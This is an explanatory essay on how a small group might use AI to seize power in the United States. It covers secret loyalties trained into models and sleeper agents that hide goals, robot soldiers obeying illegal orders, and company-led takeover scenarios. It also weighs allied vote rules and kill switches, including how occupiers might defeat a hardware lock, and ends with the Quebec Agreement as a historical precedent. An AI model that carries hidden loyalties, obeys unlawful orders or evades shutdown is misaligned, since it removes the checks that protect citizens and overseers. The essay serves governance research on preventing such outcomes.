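# Allied oversight and domestic American checks against an AI-enabled seizure of power

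## How a small group could use AI to seize power, and what a check must do

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group that depends on advanced artificial intelligence. This differs from the older worry that AI systems might slip out of human control, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey someone who wanted to overthrow a government. Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, so writing about it combines history and forecasting.

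Much of the discussion concerns the United States, where the leading AI developers are based. The people best placed to use AI to seize power there are the president, who commands the armed forces and the executive branch, and the heads of the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A president who did so would be staging a self-coup, an unlawful seizure of further power by a leader already in office. Proposed domestic safeguards include courts, Congress, a requirement that several companies take part, divided control over the models, and protection for whistleblowers. Another proposal is allied oversight, a formal right of friendly governments to inspect, vote on or block decisions in a US-led AI project. Any of these safeguards is of little use unless it still works after the person it is meant to stop has begun to act.

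### Why seizing power has taken so many people

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the economy running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, starts from this dependence. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough, but only where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So even a small group of plotters needs a great many other people not to resist.

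This dependence usually restrains a leader when people refuse to carry out orders. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the firing of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out the order. A third official fired the prosecutor, but the refusals turned the order into a public scandal.

Large projects create the same need for cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Most did not know they were building an atomic bomb, so a large staff restrains its leaders only if it can tell what it is working on. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and economies have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take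 part. They worry that people could lose this influence slowly, without anyone plotting it, but the loss would also help a plotter, because a general strike does little harm to a government that can replace the strikers with machines.

AI could remove the dependence by doing the work. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run as many copies as their chips allow. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run the equivalent of between 1 million and 10 billion human workers by 2030, if AI by then uses computation as efficiently as the brain does. They divide the company's projected computing power, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of the computation a human brain performs, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The range is so wide only because estimates for the brain vary so much.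 Even the low end is not far below the number of Americans on active military duty, and the copies would work around the clock.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people. Davidson and colleagues assume a slightly different set of capabilities, with AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills a coup needs, such as weapons design, cyber attack and political strategy, and robots that can stand in for soldiers. In April 2025 they wrote that this was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

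It could come sooner through an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress that begins once AI does most AI research, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Something like this may have started. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. rahulxyz (2026) quotes the passage in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* to argue that readers should ignore such warnings, since the companies that issue them keep releasing stronger models. That is a fair complaint about the companies' conduct, but it does not bear on whether the acceleration is real.

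### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which advanced AI would make a coup easier.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution. This can happen without a plot. In one scenario, military officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Clearer rules would help but not fully solve the problem, because leaders do have legitimate authority, and it is hard to say in advance what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis where the courts and the president disagree about what the law is.

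Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group that has been deliberately trained into an AI system. Davidson and colleagues think company executives are the most likely culprits. A chief executive whose research staff are mostly AI systems could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, until the company's systems were running inside the armed forces. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although in April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues accept that detection might keep up, because auditors can test a model on enormous numbers of inputs and search its training data for signs of tampering. But they worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are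 auditing, and too little access to its models and data.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, where only a handful of people can use the most powerful systems. Rising costs, a government decision to centralise development, or one company's lead in automated research could bring this about. Executives could also keep their company's best model to themselves and cite security. Exclusive access is the only one of these factors that does not require the army or the civil service to have adopted AI. Someone with sole use of superhuman weapons research could build a new force without relying on an existing one, so inspecting AI only when the military buys it would miss the attempt.

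### Executive-led, company-led and joint seizures

The executive-led seizure combines several scenarios from Davidson and colleagues. A popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch, on condition that they put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, and AI replaces them and many others. The courts, under pressure, let the programme continue. Meanwhile, the armed forces receive robots that will obey even illegal orders from the president. When Congress blocks one of the president's plans, the president declares martial law, the robots enforce it, and the president disbands Congress, though the Constitution gives presidents no power to do so. In another version, without robots, a head of state with sole use of superhuman political strategy wins landslide elections, prosecutes opponents selectively, and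 launches a cyber attack that everyone blames on a foreign power. The head of state then gains emergency powers, and by the time the legislature is removed, nobody is left who can effectively object.

A company-led seizure starts when the company automates its own research, pulls ahead of its rivals and replaces its employees. It earns or raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials and patrol the capital. The company could also act more quietly by selling the government AI systems that are secretly loyal to the company, then waiting to use them.

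Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that the top American companies have stayed within a few months of one another, and argues that an intelligence explosion would turn the same few months into a far larger gap in ability. If research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The police and the military might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. Cotra says explicitly that this depends on how fast the takeoff is. Building the factories looks like the least plausible step in the open version of a takeover, because a government would have to overlook or tolerate a great deal of construction.

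In a joint seizure by an AI company and a president, each supplies what the other lacks. The company has the weights, the chips and the ability to alter the models. The president can classify the work, steer military procurement and call off regulators. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario that would suit them. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and fear of China leads the government to merge all American AI development into a classified project under a nine-seat council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the seats and provides the council's security systems and AI advisers, which subtly favour Apex. The president in that story is not part of the scheme and loses to it. If the president joined, the seizure would take fewer steps. The two would agree whom the models will serve, secrecy would keep auditors and most of Congress away, the military would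 install the systems, and the president would give the orders.

### How likely this is

The most specific estimates are recent and rough. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 26 November 2026), a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both conditions hold, the chance of reaching that outcome in this way falls to about 12%. The post describes its numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, and the model's inputs are gut estimates too.

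Heads of government are involved in more than half of that 23%. The two routes that contribute the most are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democratic countries in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%. The reason given is that a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The 8% could also be read as covering every route that includes a company leader, but that reason fits the narrower reading.

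The 23% is a worldwide figure, so none of these percentages estimates the chance of a coup in the United States. It includes an autocracy winning the race, which no American court or whistleblower law can prevent, and it excludes a seizure of power in Washington that leaves the rest of the world independent. The ordering of the routes is more useful than the percentages. If the reason for the low company-only figure is right, a company's most important check is its own government, and that check is gone if the two seize power together.

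### Five questions for any safeguard

A check is any person, body or device outside the seizing group that can detect the attempt and stop or delay it. Davidson and colleagues would prefer that American AI development not be merged into a single project, because few outsiders could then audit it. If it is merged, they want the project overseen by several governmental bodies, "including legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied nations". They do not explain there what allies would add to the domestic bodies. Allies could add independence, since a US president cannot dismiss a foreign minister in London or Tokyo, but that minister commands no police in Washington. Five questions help to weigh that independence against the lack of enforcement power, and they also apply to the domestic safeguards.

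1. Can it see the attempt? Secret loyalties are hidden by design, and the models that matter most may never leave the company that built them. An overseer who reads only what the project chooses to report will learn of a seizure when everyone else does.

2. Does it have authority to object? A journalist may discover a plot and have no power to order anyone to stop. Formal power is not quite enough either, because an order binds only if the people or machines receiving it treat it as binding.

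3. Does it hold something the seizing group cannot simply take? This could be a part of the armed forces, a key without which the weights will not run, or a rival model of equal strength. A body with only a right of consultation has nothing to withhold.

4. Can it act in time? Rose Hadshar, one of the authors of *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not carry over to AI speeds. The study itself gives a sense of the gap. An AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, does 30 days of human thinking in a day. A two-week wait for a court hearing would give it the equivalent of 420.

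5. Is it hard to remove beforehand? Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could strip away many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. They expect some to survive because removal takes another party's consent, as when a government wants to change the terms on which a company supplies its AI. They also suspect that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opening appeared, in which case even a safeguard that a determined plotter could dismantle would prevent some of the attempts.

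## A proposed allied AGI project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes

The most detailed design for allied oversight is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. Nine democracies would own a single project to build AGI and ban frontier training runs outside it. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and does not plan to take the work further. He published it because a sudden political shift could lead leaders to set up such a project quickly, and they would need a concrete proposal to start from. The detail also lets readers work out what the allies could and could not stop.

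### What the founders would share

The proposed founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. Other countries and companies could buy shares. Countries that stay outside but stop training frontier models would count as "in good standing" and receive some equity and cheap access to the project's AI. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

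The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. MacAskill includes both measures in case the United States defects, for instance by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

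The model for the proposed project is Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, although the United States had the technology and money to go ahead alone. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% beyond the American votes, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

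MacAskill keeps Intelsat's weighted votes, higher bar for important decisions, outside contractors and interim agreement that members renegotiate later. His proposal also includes kill switches, which have no counterpart in this account of Intelsat. Intelsat had less need of them because controlling its telephone satellites would not have enabled anyone to overthrow a government.

### Counting the votes

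Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%, which is less than 2% each if split evenly. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, half in equal portions and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages. Companies may buy some of it but cannot vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can carry them alone. This is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the core idea as giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions while "letting the US call the shots day to day". Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix counts these as major:

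- which company gets the development contract
- limits on the model spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave (one example is a rule against loyalty to any single country or person)
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to refuse a country that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
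- changes to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

The United States can block any decision, because all the other shareholders together have only 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block a major decision, because the remaining five would be too few to approve it. The allies have this power only because founders are counted as well as votes. If only votes counted, all eight allied founders could object and the other shareholders could still outvote them with up to 85%.

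These figures assume that every share carries a vote, which is unlikely. Shares that companies buy do not, and shares that nobody has bought yet presumably do not either. The 10% for countries in good standing is doubtful too, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries are not members. The American share of the votes rises as other shares drop out:

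| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% |

In the last two cases, the United States passes the two-thirds threshold on its own. One of these cases would probably apply on the day the project opened, before it had sold any shares. From then on, the allies' only protection in a vote would be the rule that six founders must agree. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes this rule, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share. Under that wording, the United States could rewrite the model spec or amend the treaty by itself. The omission looks like a mistake, and one sentence would fix it, but negotiators working from the draft in a hurry could easily miss it.

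The rule on enforcement is harder to repair. Enforcement counts as a major decision, so the other members can never win a vote to enforce the agreement against the United States. They can withhold approval for something the project wants to do, but if the United States goes ahead anyway, they have to fall back on the kill switches, the divided weights and whatever trade pressure they can apply.

### Whether a coalition is safer than one democracy

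MacAskill gives two reasons for expecting a coalition of democracies to be less prone to authoritarianism than a single democracy. First, each country will fear that the others could disempower it, so it will insist on checks and balances before it joins. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

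In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) use what they call a very simplified model to estimate this risk. They assume a 20% chance at any one time that the leader of a given democracy has authoritarian impulses. If n countries would have to work together to make the project autocratic, the chance that all n leaders have such impulses is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four countries.

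The result depends almost entirely on n, which varies within MacAskill's design. Under the founders' rule, a president would need five other governments to push through a major decision, so n is six and the chance falls below 0.01%. For an ordinary decision, n is one and the risk is back at 20%. The same is true if the president skips the vote and sends troops to a data centre in Virginia. The point about the median leader has the same weakness, since the United States can outvote everyone else on ordinary decisions whatever the median leader wants.

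The formula also treats the leaders' ambitions as unrelated. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar's proposal, pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots. Voters might treat national elections as contests for control of the global project, which could create "a single global polity with a single point of failure". Even a 2% chance that one political movement brings authoritarians to power in four member countries at once would be more than ten times the 0.16% in the footnote. Requiring more governments for a seizure of power still reduces the risk, but probably by much less than the formula implies.

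Another commenter, damc4, was open to a government-led project that spread training over many small computers, but doubted that a government should run a centralised one. Elections and parliaments work to some extent, damc4 argued, but nobody has tried them where officials could seize so much power so quickly. The post partly answers this objection, because MacAskill and Hadshar expect the government to step in even if a private company builds AGI first, and the public project that followed would be hasty and include no allies.

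MacAskill worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions, and rules that require six governments to agree could delay urgent decisions. More participants would also make it harder to keep the weights and the research secret. His remaining worry, which bears most directly on coups, is that the project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. How serious this is depends on the alternative. If the United States would otherwise run a government project alone, bringing in allies adds overseers and takes away very little. If the alternative is several competing companies under regulation, the allied project replaces them with one organisation in which a single government has the majority. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with much uncertainty, that centralising development is probably net bad because of the risk of concentrated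 power. MacAskill has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now gives more weight to a milder intelligence explosion, and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

### The president casts the American vote

The proposal treats each country as one voter, and the president would normally instruct the American representative. A president trying to seize power would therefore start with a majority on everything outside the list of major decisions.

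The list still covers two of the steps such a president would need. One is the model spec, where a rule against loyalty to any single person would exclude robot soldiers that put the president above the law. The other is deployment, where four founders could refuse to release a model to the armed forces. Both steps come before the army and the civil service depend on AI, when refusing would do the allies fairly little harm. A president who wanted to appear to act legally would have to complete both steps under these rules.

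Allied oversight offers less protection against a seizure of power once the founders have approved a model for general use. The draft treaty treats the timing of a model's deployment as a major decision, but it does not say whether each new use needs another vote. A president could use a system the allies had approved for office work to replace officials who refuse illegal orders. To stop this, foreign governments would have to take risks for the sake of Americans. They joined because they feared American domination, and a president who left them alone and kept paying their share of the profits would give them little reason to intervene. A president could also threaten them with tariffs or the loss of military protection.

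One clause might protect Americans more directly. The project would promise countries in good standing that AI will not be used to violate any country's sovereignty "or to persecute people on its own soil". If "its own" covers member countries, a president who used the project's AI against domestic opponents would break that promise, but enforcing it would still take American votes.

The company contracted to train the models could try to seize power by giving them a secret loyalty. The founders would vote on a document describing how the models should behave, but the company could add a secret loyalty without changing that document. The draft treaty provides for checks on members that train large models outside the project, but it sets out no comparable inspection of the contractor inside it. Allies might find a hidden loyalty if they had their own inspectors and full access to the training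 process, and the treaty would need to grant them both. Kill switches would be more useful against a company than against a president, because the American government could secure the building while the founders decided what to do.

### What a kill switch is worth against the government in the building

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that authorities can fairly easily shut down a dangerous AI system that runs only in data centres, provided they control the site. An Australian prime minister would find it harder to shut down a data centre in Virginia if American soldiers were guarding it. The outcome would depend on how the switch works, which MacAskill does not specify.

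In the simplest version of a remote shutdown, the allies send a command over a network, and equipment at the site cuts the power or disables the chips. This works if they send the command before the soldiers arrive, but after that someone can unplug the receiver and the command won't reach the equipment.

In a stronger version, the chips run only while they keep receiving fresh coded permission from the founders, so cutting the cable stops them. The occupiers would then have to defeat the lock in the hardware. They would have the chips, skilled engineers and perhaps very capable AI running elsewhere, and it is hard to say whether this would take days or months. Even a few weeks could matter if Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces used that time. But the same lock would let any founder, or anyone who hacked one, halt the whole project, unless stopping the chips required several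 founders to withhold permission.

MacAskill mentions another variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time, and American soldiers in Virginia could not prevent it. If all the allies did this, the project would lose up to half of its computing power, so the group seizing power could run fewer copies of the AI and its research would be slower. The United States would also be the only founder with any of the project's chips. The threat might deter a president who was still undecided about seizing power, but carrying it out after a seizure could make the allies even weaker.

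Existing technology and law mostly give the United States control of AI shutdown switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that disabling chips remotely concentrates control in the few states that produce them, among which the United States is currently dominant. Researchers have proposed requiring approval from several governments, but nobody has implemented a detailed design. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require AI companies to build in shutdown controls and would let the secretary order their use after a serious incident. Because the president can dismiss the secretary, these controls could help against a company but would do little against the White House.

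Even the data centres outside the United States might not be fully under allied control. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues studied 775 data centre projects outside the country and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity. They warn that claiming jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily give a government control of it. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, no contract or corporate structure can put American-owned cloud services abroad entirely beyond Washington's reach. The founders could reduce this problem by hiring only allied operators. If they let American cloud companies run the sites in Germany or Japan, a president might be able to interfere with the allied half of the project as well as the American half.

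### Whether the United States would accept the terms, and keep them

MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept shared kill switches. He lists several attractions of the project as a whole: allies would share the cost, bring talent and guarantee the supply of chips. Allies could also pressure the United States. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need, and others could close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. He argues that these threats would not need to be very credible, because the terms require so little of the United States.

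That argument counts against the proposal as a safeguard. The terms are easy for the United States to accept because they leave it in charge of nearly everything, and the US government is most likely to remove the parts that would restrain a determined president. An American president who does not want to be a dictator might still accept strong terms in order to bind a successor. MacAskill comes close to this point when he lists extra checks and balances among the benefits to the United States. But he also thinks American leaders will probably see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, and he expects that view to make an international project less likely.

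The allies would also need a way to hold the United States to the terms. Their strongest leverage is the supply chain, but according to Forethought's study of Intelsat, that leverage could weaken once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. Intelsat is a partly encouraging precedent. The United States agreed in 1964 to renegotiate, and from 1973 its vote was capped at 40%. But it expected its technological lead to shrink, and it was giving up later influence in exchange for control over the early decisions. A country whose lead was growing would have less reason to make that trade. The Quebec Agreement of 1943, a more military precedent, is less encouraging, because the veto it gave Britain over the use of the American atomic bomb lasted only until 1948.

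The interim terms in MacAskill's draft would run until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. In a fast intelligence explosion, a seizure of power would be most likely during those five years, when the United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. In 2025, Forethought left open whether members could enforce their commitments after one of them had gained a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill's answer is the kill switches and divided weights, both of which have to work without the consent of the US government, which controls the American sites.

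## Britain's veto over the American atomic bomb, 1943 to 1948

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for an allied veto over a decisive American technology. For a little over four years, the United States was bound by a promise to Britain not to use the bomb against any other country without British consent. Britain consented once, to the bomb's use against Japan, and never refused consent before giving up the veto in January 1948.

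### A secret promise between two leaders

British scientists did much of the pioneering research on the bomb, but Britain lacked the resources to build one. According to Brown, in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, it did not have the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium isotopes. Sir John Anderson, the minister who ran the British project, worried that the research was "a dwindling asset", and the Americans became reluctant to let British scientists join their project.

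President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill ended the standoff on 19 August 1943 by signing the Quebec Agreement. In its five articles, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two countries promise never to use the bomb against each other, and add that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". Neither may pass information to anyone else unless both agree. Churchill also gives up any interest in the postwar industrial uses of atomic energy beyond what the US president considers fair. The agreement therefore gave Churchill a veto over American use of the bomb against other countries, and gave Roosevelt the power to limit Britain's future nuclear industry.

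The last article set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee agreed the programme of work, divided scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant, but always "subject to the control of the respective Governments". The agreement has no terms on how long the promises last, how a government should ask for consent, or what happens if one country goes ahead without it. The Americans had the bombs and the aircraft, and Britain had no physical means of blocking their use, like the second key it later held for some American-built missiles.

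Very few people knew about the bomb or the agreement. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) shows from the British archives that Churchill repeatedly refused to brief the War Cabinet or the Chiefs of Staff fully. "What can they do about it?" he wrote in the margin of one of Anderson's requests. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, later said that he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb until then. In a 1951 parliamentary debate, a member recalled giving the House of Commons some details of the agreement in October 1945 (Hansard, 1951). The US Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

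### Nine weeks to say yes

On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, a British member of the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb. Anderson asked Churchill for his views on 2 May. Churchill sent a short reply on 21 May, and Anderson drafted Wilson's orders the same day. Churchill returned them with minor changes on 18 June and initialled the final approval on 1 July. Churchill had the papers for about seven of the nine weeks, and his only discussion with Anderson was about the form the consent should take.

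The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that it "took note" of British agreement to the use of the weapon against Japan. Britain named no targets and set no conditions, so its consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further attacks. Britain also sent a scientist and an officer to fly in the observation plane at Nagasaki, to show that it accepted a share of the responsibility.

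Historians disagree about why Churchill agreed so readily to the bomb's use. John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, who wrote the official British histories, held that Britain was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted. Others, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb for its value against the Soviet Union after the war. Hymans thinks Churchill had not understood how much the bomb would change, and dates his change of mind to 22 July, when he read the full report of the first test, three weeks after he had approved the bomb's use. Churchill's slowness fits this explanation, though he might also have been slow because he thought his answer made no difference. Whatever his reasons, he had kept the cabinet and the military staff from examining the question properly.

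Some of the few officials who did know had been worried for more than a year. In March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the world faced a choice between international control of atomic energy and an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted the government to study international control and, before long, to approach the Russians. Churchill rejected the idea then and again in April. Anderson and his allies then sent the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make the case in person. Churchill kept interrupting him, and Bohr later said he had been scolded like a schoolboy. Anderson and his allies helped Bohr reach Roosevelt in August, and Bohr came away hopeful, but in September Churchill and Roosevelt jointly rejected international control and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

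Although the veto formally belonged to Britain, Churchill alone controlled it. He wanted a permanent union of British and American interests, and in May 1944 he wrote of the Americans, "I have no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us". An allied veto held by one leader gives a president only one more person to win over. The founding countries of MacAskill's proposed AGI project would be harder to win over if each needed its cabinet's or parliament's approval for major votes, though this would cause more delay.

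The right to be consulted may have mattered even though Britain never used it to refuse. The Americans did ask, although Britain could not have stopped them. At the same Pentagon meeting, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told the British what he had advised the president to tell Stalin. The British ambassador, Lord Halifax, had suggested to Stimson that the Japanese should get 48 hours' warning, but the Americans dropped the bomb without giving it. Churchill also urged President Truman at Potsdam to ease the surrender terms. Hymans accepts that Britain could hardly have vetoed a use the Americans were determined on, but takes seriously Anderson's belief that an early diplomatic effort, which Churchill never let him make, could have influenced them.

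### How Congress cut Britain off

In September 1944 Roosevelt had also promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war until both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation", but Truman and Attlee soon disagreed about what it meant. Attlee wanted help with Britain's new atomic programme. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain to build a plutonium reactor. This account comes from *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, a State Department official. Attlee asked King to take a strong position on what they had signed, but King declined, according to a letter published by the U.S.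 State Department (1946).

Publicity was another obstacle. The United Nations Charter requires members to register new international agreements, and the Americans feared that a public atomic agreement would upset the UN talks on international control. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans answered that they would have to report those too.

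That summer Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission and tightly restricted the sharing of information with other countries. Most members of Congress did not know that the Act conflicted with a promise to an ally. Early in 1947 the new commissioners met Roger Makins, a British diplomat who had worked on the joint uranium programme. *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal)* records that they told Makins the law almost certainly forbade any exchange of vital information, whatever Britain felt about wartime promises. They added that it also obliged them to tell Congress about the uranium arrangements.

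The act left Britain's veto in place on paper, but Britain could no longer follow the weapon's development from the inside, as it had during the war.

Senators Arthur Vandenberg, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, were "very disturbed" by the veto and pressed hard for its removal, according to a note attached to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large* (1950). They objected to a foreign government having any say over an American weapon, and neither appears to have been worried about what Britain might do with the veto.

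### What Britain received for the veto

By 1947 Britain had little to teach American bomb makers, but it still had uranium that it could withhold. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946. Britain used much less than the United States and built up a stockpile of about 3,200 tons while the Americans ran short. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission told senators that some American atomic plants would have had to close without more ore.

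Britain also stood to lose a great deal of American aid. Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to rebuild Western Europe, and many members wanted to make uranium a condition of the aid. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, opposed an explicit link, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). But the department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) record that he also told the British he had brought the atomic talks forward to keep the issue out of that debate. The British must have understood that their aid could depend on the talks. Lovett had already cleared his plan with the Joint Committee, including both senators, according to his telegram to Secretary of State George Marshall, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* (1947).

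The British negotiators arrived with instructions not to give up any uranium. Halfway through the talks they went home to consult, and returned ready to agree. The settlement of 7 January 1948, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I*, changed the terms as follows.

| Subject | Before | After January 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb against another country | Both governments must consent | No restriction |
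| Giving secrets to other countries | Both governments must consent | Prior consultation |
| British industrial use of atomic energy | On terms the US president specifies | No restriction |
| Exchange of information | Full in scientific research under the Quebec Agreement, sharply restricted after the 1946 act | Agreed areas only, as far as each country's law allows |
| New uranium ore | Equal shares from July 1946 | All ore from the Belgian Congo goes to the US for two years |

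Britain also agreed to supply the Americans from its stockpile if they still ran short. In return it received freedom to develop civilian atomic power and limited exchanges of information in nine areas. The two countries kept their joint committee and continued to buy uranium together. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, assured the congressional Joint Committee that the information terms were "heavily loaded in our favor". Vandenberg said the negotiators had obtained more than he had thought possible. Arneson later acknowledged that, because of the 1946 act, the United States shared less than Britain would have liked.

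Britain still had uranium to bargain with when it lost its veto. But it depended on the United States for aid and protection, which made that leverage risky to use, and Lovett argued that nobody in the Western world would be safe if American bomb production slowed down. Britain had also begun to develop its own atomic weapons. In March 1948 its embassy told the State Department that British scientists had been working on them since the beginning of 1947.

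### Whether a public treaty would have lasted longer

The Quebec Agreement was an executive agreement, which a president can make alone, whereas a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The 1948 settlement took the form of minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, partly because, as Lovett explained, such an informal arrangement did not need Senate approval. Less than two years earlier, the British had proposed using committee minutes as a basis for cooperation, and the Americans had refused.

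A president's spoken promise was an even weaker check. Attlee came to Washington in December 1950, after press reports that Truman was considering using the bomb in China. Truman told him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better. The next day American officials drafted two sentences on the subject for the joint communiqué, and they later insisted that these were the entire US position. Jessup notes that the British left Truman's promise out of the minutes they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

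If the Senate had approved the veto in public, Congress would at least have known about it when it wrote the 1946 act. Britain could have appealed to the senators who had voted for it, and ending it would have meant an open quarrel. A treaty would not have made the veto safe, since a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, but it would have made the veto politically harder to drop than a secret agreement.

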